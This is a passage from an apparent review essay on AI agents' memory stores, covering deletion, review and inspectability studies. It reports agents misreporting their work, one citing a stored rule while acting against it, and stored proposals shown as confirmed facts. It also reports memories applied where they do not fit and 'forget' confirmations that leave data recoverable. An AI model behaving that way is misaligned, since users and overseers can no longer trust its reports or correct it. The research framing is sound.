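An agent still knows a good deal after a user deletes all of its entries. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) points out that an agent can get information from the model's weights and from its tools. In the staging example, the agent could open the configuration file and find the database name again. The weights may also contain habits that didn't come from any session and aren't recorded in any entry, such as treating a staging system as safe to wipe. A reader who finds nothing in the store about wiping databases can't conclude that the agent won't wipe one.

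It is more plausible that the store is complete if that means only what the agent learned in earlier sessions, since ordinary use doesn't change the weights. But a product may keep other records of those sessions. Ding and colleagues report that ChatGPT users can view, update and delete saved memories, turn memory off, or use temporary chats. Users have to delete chats, files and data in connected apps separately, and OpenAI has published less about what it derives from these sources. A user who checks the list of saved memories therefore can't tell whether ChatGPT has kept anything else. Claude Code's automatic notes are easier to check, because they are files on the user's own machine and a command lists those loaded in the current session.

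ChatGPT's list also contains much that users never asked it to save. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed ChatGPT data that 80 people had requested under EU data protection law and donated. The data contained 2,050 memory entries, only 84 of which (4%) followed a message with an explicit request such as "remember" or "note that". The search for such phrases would have missed requests worded differently, but *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found a similar share, 4.64%, among 7,051 memory updates.

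About 84% of the entries that Dash and colleagues studied were directly grounded in what the user had said. Just over half contained psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure in major career decisions. ChatGPT had saved health information on 35% of participants, although OpenAI says in its documentation that it trains the system not to save sensitive details unless a user asks. These shares are rough because GPT-4o labelled the personal data, and it agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample. Still, the findings show that readable entries let people find out what a company has recorded about them.

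*Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) notes that users see a store's contents at one moment, but not what the software discarded or whether it ever reinforced an entry. If a dreaming pass had deleted E2, the rule that Dana must approve deployments, a new colleague reading the other three entries wouldn't know that anything was missing.

### Large stores and misleading entries

People often don't read a store even when they can. For *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 developers who regularly use coding agents, and went through their logs, instruction files and agent memories with them. One opened the memory that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had built and found over a thousand lines, many of them about the details of past tasks. As their instruction files grew, 11 of the 12 rarely read them in full and couldn't confirm which rules the agent followed. Nobody maintained the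 memory continuously, and 10 usually looked at it only after something had gone wrong, when reading it can help explain the error but is too late to prevent it.

Even someone who reads every line can be misled if an entry is more definite than its evidence. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) audited the stores of two agents after conversations that included proposals the user had never accepted. Proposals that reached the store appeared as confirmed information or facts about the user 86% to 100% of the time. For example, if an agent suggests deploying on Mondays and the user changes the subject, the store might still contain the entry "The team deploys on Mondays", and a colleague who read it later would have no reason to doubt it.

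The effects of a change can also be hard to see in the text. In *Self-Regression-Test*, Yi, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked 18 graduate students in software engineering to review changes to agents' skills, which are reusable instructions, sometimes with code. Each student judged, for 60 changes, whether the skill would still do what it did before. The researchers checked the answers against an independent audit that ran the skills.

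| What the reviewer saw | Correct judgments | Time per change |
|---|---|---|
| The differences between the two versions | 54.8% | 95 seconds |
| The differences and three records of past runs | About 67% | 83 seconds |
| The differences and automatic tests with their results | 84.6% | 61 seconds |

The 67% is an average of the published success rates for harmful and harmless changes. The researchers balanced the two kinds of change, so guessing would have been right about half the time. Reviewers who read only the differences did hardly better. They did much better with the tests, but they could also have done well by copying the test results.

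In one example from the paper, a new version of a skill uses a better search component but drops a step that removed duplicates. The answers look right until a search returns duplicates. An entry such as E1 is easier to review because it states one fact and its main effect is obvious. "Avoid loading data into staging" is more like a skill, since a reader has to imagine all the tasks in which the agent might apply it.

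### Altering notes to see whether behaviour follows

In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) more directly tested the claim that agents act on their notes as written. They altered what agents had stored and measured whether the agents' success rates changed. They compared raw records of successful attempts at similar tasks with lessons that a model had written from past attempts.

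| Alteration | Raw records | Lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Keeps the heading and removes the content | Same |
| Irrelevant | Uses records from unrelated tasks | Uses sentences such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion" |
| Scrambled | Shuffles the steps | Corrupts parts of the text |
| Filler | Not tested | Uses strings of symbols |

The tests covered four memory systems and models ranging from one with 1.7 billion parameters to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On most tasks, removing the raw records or replacing them with irrelevant ones lowered success substantially. Altering the lessons usually made little difference. Larger models completed more tasks, but changing the lessons affected them just as little.

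One possible explanation is that the raw records overshadowed the lessons. To test this, Zhao and colleagues ran ReasoningBank, which stores only lessons, on tasks in simulated websites. Removing the lessons lowered success, but replacing them with irrelevant sentences or symbols had negligible effects and sometimes raised success slightly. The agent apparently benefited from having text in that place, regardless of its meaning, so a person who read the lessons to predict the agent's behavior could easily have been misled.

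The researchers suggest three causes. Many lessons are too vague to guide an action. The models also give more weight to the current task than to stored lessons, according to a method that estimates how much each part of the prompt influences the output. And on some tasks, the model's existing knowledge is enough. For example, a Qwen3 model with its normal memory scored 62% and 48% on two sets of 100 questions that each require several facts. When the researchers altered either the records or the lessons, it scored between 63% and 65% on the first set and between 43% and 47% on the second.

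These results don't show that agents ignore their notes, because an agent can change its actions and still have the same success rate. The study describes cases in which an agent succeeded without lessons and failed with them. In the shopping tasks, 45% of these failures with Gemini-2.5-Flash and 79% with Qwen3-32B happened because the lessons distracted the agent from its goal.

The alterations were also a limited test of whether the lessons' meaning affects the agent. One printed lesson recommends looking up a person's exact name when search results are ambiguous, which a capable model might do anyway. The corrupted version adds error markers but leaves most of the advice readable. Changing a fact that calls for a particular action, such as the database name in E1, would be a better test, but the study measured only overall success.

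Other experiments show that specific notes can have large effects. Small Qwen3 models followed an outdated room booking almost every time when they had no other information, and GPT-5.4's own lessons made it fail puzzles that it had solved without them. Agents probably act on specific information, especially if they can't get it elsewhere, and make much less use of general advice. A person therefore learns more about what an agent will do from E1 than from "Check your work carefully before deploying".

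### Silent contextual misalignment

An agent can also follow an entry in a situation where it doesn't apply. *Operative Contexts* calls it silent contextual misalignment when outdated, uncertain or wrongly scoped information guides an agent without the user noticing. Suppose the agent also works for a second team and, following E2, holds up that team's release until Dana approves it. The user sees only that the release is late, and a person who reads the store will find nothing wrong with E2, because it is true and clearly worded.

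*Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI companions, gives examples of companions using memories that may well have been accurate but didn't suit the moment. When one user asked for something iced to cool down, the companion followed a stored preference and reminded them not to have anything cold. In a role-play, a companion abandoned a life-or-death conflict to soothe a remembered fear of thunder.

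*Operative Contexts* proposes contextual inspectability as a remedy. The agent would show which information is guiding its current action, so that the user can correct it. The 12 developers Zhang and colleagues interviewed wanted much the same thing. None could see which memory the agent was following while it worked, and 11 couldn't tell afterwards whether it had used, ignored or misapplied a particular entry. Seven had asked the agent to repeat what it remembered. That shows whether the agent can recall an entry, but agents can retrieve the right evidence and still fail to act on it.

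An agent's report of which memories it is using can also be wrong. In an example from Zhang and colleagues' paper, a coding agent cites a rule that the server must recompute order totals from stored prices, but writes that it is taking the total from the customer's request. Their system, MemoSync, displays these citations as the agent works, so a developer can notice the mismatch and stop the run. After each turn, a language model uses a separate copy of the conversation to check whether the agent followed each entry, but this check can also be mistaken.

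### What remains after a deletion

An edit to a store is useful only if it reaches everything that depends on the old entry. Deleting E1 doesn't automatically remove E4 ("The nightly export reads from db-2"), and the old name may remain in summaries, transcripts and backups. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes content that people can still read, information that still influences decisions, and information that someone can reconstruct from summaries or skills.

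Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, measured how much private information survives deletion. They added 71 secrets, such as door codes, to ten long conversations, and a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters wrote summaries and facts from the conversations. They then had the system forget the messages that contained the secrets. An attacker with all the files and current encryption keys could still recover 70 of the 71 secrets after ordinary deletion. Encrypting each message and destroying its key reduced this only to 67, because the model had copied most of the secrets into other entries. Both methods removed only the original messages, so the results apply only when the copies are left in place.

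The paper's own system, LinEra, left no recoverable secrets. It derives the key for each entry from the keys of everything the model had in its context when it wrote the entry. Destroying one message's key therefore makes every entry written from that message unreadable, along with anything derived from those entries, so the software doesn't need to find them first.

This method also destroys entries that have nothing to do with the secret. If an entry depends on $f$ earlier messages and the user deletes a random share $p$ of all messages, the entry survives with a probability of about

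$$(1-p)^f.$$

If each message has a 1% chance of being deleted ($p = 0.01$), an entry that depends on 4 messages has a 96% chance of surviving, and one that depends on 180 has a 16% chance. In the experiment, deleting 1% of messages erased 73.0% of the entries when the model summarized whole sessions with earlier summaries in view, and 3.8% when it extracted facts from four messages at a time. In both cases, rewriting the lost entries from the surviving messages restored the quality of the model's answers.

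If the agent had E1 in its context when it wrote E2, LinEra would erase the approval rule together with the database name. This may be acceptable for a leaked password, but not for an outdated database name, where marking E4 unknown is enough. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) describes a more selective design that follows recorded links from a deleted memory to its summaries and reflections but preserves material they share with other memories. The design also keeps a list of deleted memories so that a search won't return them. Because the list contains identifiers, it might not stop a dreaming pass from writing the same information again as a new entry.

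Deleted memories can remain readable on disk. Ameur and colleagues gave Mem0 six messages, some containing secrets, then used its search and delete functions to remove the related entries. Afterwards, no active entry mentioned a secret, so an agent searching the store would not find one. But all three secrets were still on disk, partly because Mem0's history database keeps the text of deleted entries, and someone with access to the files could read them.

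A user may also ask the agent to forget something without opening the store. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, tested this with 135 requests in 50 invented conversations. To pass, a system had to have stored the information, then stop revealing it even in response to indirect questions or role-play, keep unrelated memories, and still be able to learn similar facts. None of the six memory systems passed more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%). The systems either left the information recoverable or deleted far more than the user had asked. This is a demanding standard, but a user who receives a confirmation would probably assume that the agent had met most of it.

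Some of the remaining information is hard to find because no single entry states it. *MemCut* (2026), a benchmark with 456 hand-designed secrets, includes some that a reader can still infer from other entries after the message that disclosed them is gone. Deleting an entry during a session may also be too late. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) found that deleting the stored record in a running agent changed nothing, because the information remained in the agent's answer, summary, plan and cache. A user who deletes E1 while the agent is loading data therefore also has to stop the run.

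### Version history and review before adoption

Several tools help a reader check how a store has changed. A version history shows what an entry contained on an earlier date, and comparing versions shows which lines a dreaming pass added or removed. Source links let a reader check an entry against the file or conversation it came from. Park's system, Kumiho, provides both a history and source links. Letta keeps memories as text files in Git, which programmers use to track changes to code. Park, who sells a competing product, points out that Git can detect when two agents edit the same text but can't resolve a contradiction in meaning. It also doesn't identify entries in other files that depend on the change, as E4 depends on E1.

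Developers can also check a rewritten store before the agent starts using it. Anthropic offers this option for dreaming, and Kumiho can do a trial run of consolidation. In the staging example, a reviewer might see that the pass has replaced db-2 with db-5, marked E4 unknown and labelled E3 a guess. The reviewer could check all three changes against the transcript, but checking 100 would take more than two and a half hours at the speed of the students in Yi and colleagues' experiment.

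The experiment also suggests that a reviewer should test the new store as well as read it. A developer could give the agent the same tasks with the old and the new store and compare its actions. With the new store, the agent should now use db-5 when asked to load test data into staging, and it should still ask Dana when asked to deploy. Such tests won't catch every harmful change. In a separate trial, Yi and colleagues' automatic tests missed 47% of harmful changes that involved irreversible actions, such as sending something before checking it.

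People also miss harmful changes in practice. Yi and colleagues examined 204 skill changes that an open-source project had accepted over a year. Someone later had to repair or undo 23 of them (11%) because they had broken something that used to work. This count excludes harm that nobody fixed.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a better interface helps people manage a store. They divided 132 people with experience of AI coding tools into three equal groups, and each person built two rental websites with a coding agent over about two hours. The first group had automatic memory, with a summary they could read. The second group shared a plain text file that both they and the agent could edit. The third group used MemoSync, where they approved new entries, chose which ones the agent would use for each request, and saw an audit afterwards.

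After each session, participants rated how closely each stored entry matched what they wanted the agent to remember. The average match was 88.0% with MemoSync, 77.6% with automatic memory and 66.2% with the shared file. The shared file scored lowest even though its users could read and edit all of it directly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants lost track of the file's contents as it grew.

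MemoSync users also scored higher on the programming tasks and reported no extra workload, although they did much more checking and editing. Some of their advantage in the ratings probably comes from the study's design, because people are likely to approve of entries they have already accepted. When the ratings also covered whether each entry applied to the right project or session, the difference between MemoSync and automatic memory was no longer statistically significant.

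*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), an interview study about ChatGPT's memory, also found that people want detailed control and transparency at every stage, from a memory's creation to its deletion. But there is little direct evidence on what people learn by inspecting a store. Zhang and colleagues' participants judged whether entries matched their wishes, and Yi and colleagues' students judged changes to skills. Neither study had people read a whole store and predict what the agent would do next.

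### The price of readable text

An agent can also keep its beliefs in a form that people can't read. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LAMB*, represent them as vectors, which are lists of numbers. They argue that repeatedly rewriting beliefs as text can drop evidence or discard a possibility too early. For example, an agent looking for a laptop may have ruled out the dresser but still need to consider the bed, the drawer and the shelf. LAMB's belief at step $t$ is

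$$B_t = (c_t,\ \{\delta_t^i\}_{i=1}^K,\ w_t).$$

Each vector $\delta_t^i$ represents one of $K$ hypotheses, $c_t$ holds what the hypotheses have in common, and $w_t$ contains their weights. After each action, the software compares each hypothesis's prediction with what happened, then updates the vectors and weights. The language model receives the result as 12 token-sized vectors, however long the task has run.

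The closest comparison is with PABU, which keeps its beliefs as text. The table also includes Gemini-3-Flash, which read the full history of each task as text:

| Measure | PABU | LAMB | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, tasks completed | 86.5% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| ScienceWorld, tasks completed | 61.5% | 83.5% | 72.5% |
| BabyAI, progress | 89.57% | 89.60% | 86.32% |
| Crafter, progress | 32.27% | 58.64% | 50.91% |
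| Input tokens per ALFWorld task | 5,037 | 4,015 | – |
| Output tokens per ALFWorld task | 499 | 211 | – |
| Seconds per ALFWorld task | 42.0 | 18.5 | – |

LAMB used 20% fewer input tokens and 58% fewer output tokens than PABU, and took less than half the time. It also completed many more tasks in ScienceWorld, though the two performed similarly in BabyAI, where agents follow instructions in a simple grid world. The reductions were far larger compared with LAMB's base model, Qwen3-8B, without further training. When given the full history, that model used an average of 297,154 input tokens per task, partly because it needed about three times as many steps as LAMB.

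These differences don't isolate the effect of using readable text, because LAMB's training also used the simulator's record of the true state of the world, such as where each object was. This may account for some of its success. Comparisons between such systems also depend heavily on the setup. BeliefMem completed 6% of ALFWorld tasks in this study, compared with 59.9% in its developers' test. Gemini-3-Flash did better than LAMB on ALFWorld without any special training, so a capable model with a readable history can still be the better choice when the extra token use is acceptable.

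A person can't open LAMB's belief, find a wrong location and correct it. During training, part of the system learns to predict facts about the world from the vectors, and a developer could perhaps use that part to estimate what the agent believes, but only about the kinds of facts used in training. LAMB's beliefs also last for a single task, so these results don't show how well vectors would work as a memory that an agent keeps for months. Over that time, users would need to correct facts such as E1 and change rules such as E2, each of which takes one edit to a line in a text store. Losing readable text would matter less for general lessons if, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the agent does about as well when strings of symbols replace them.
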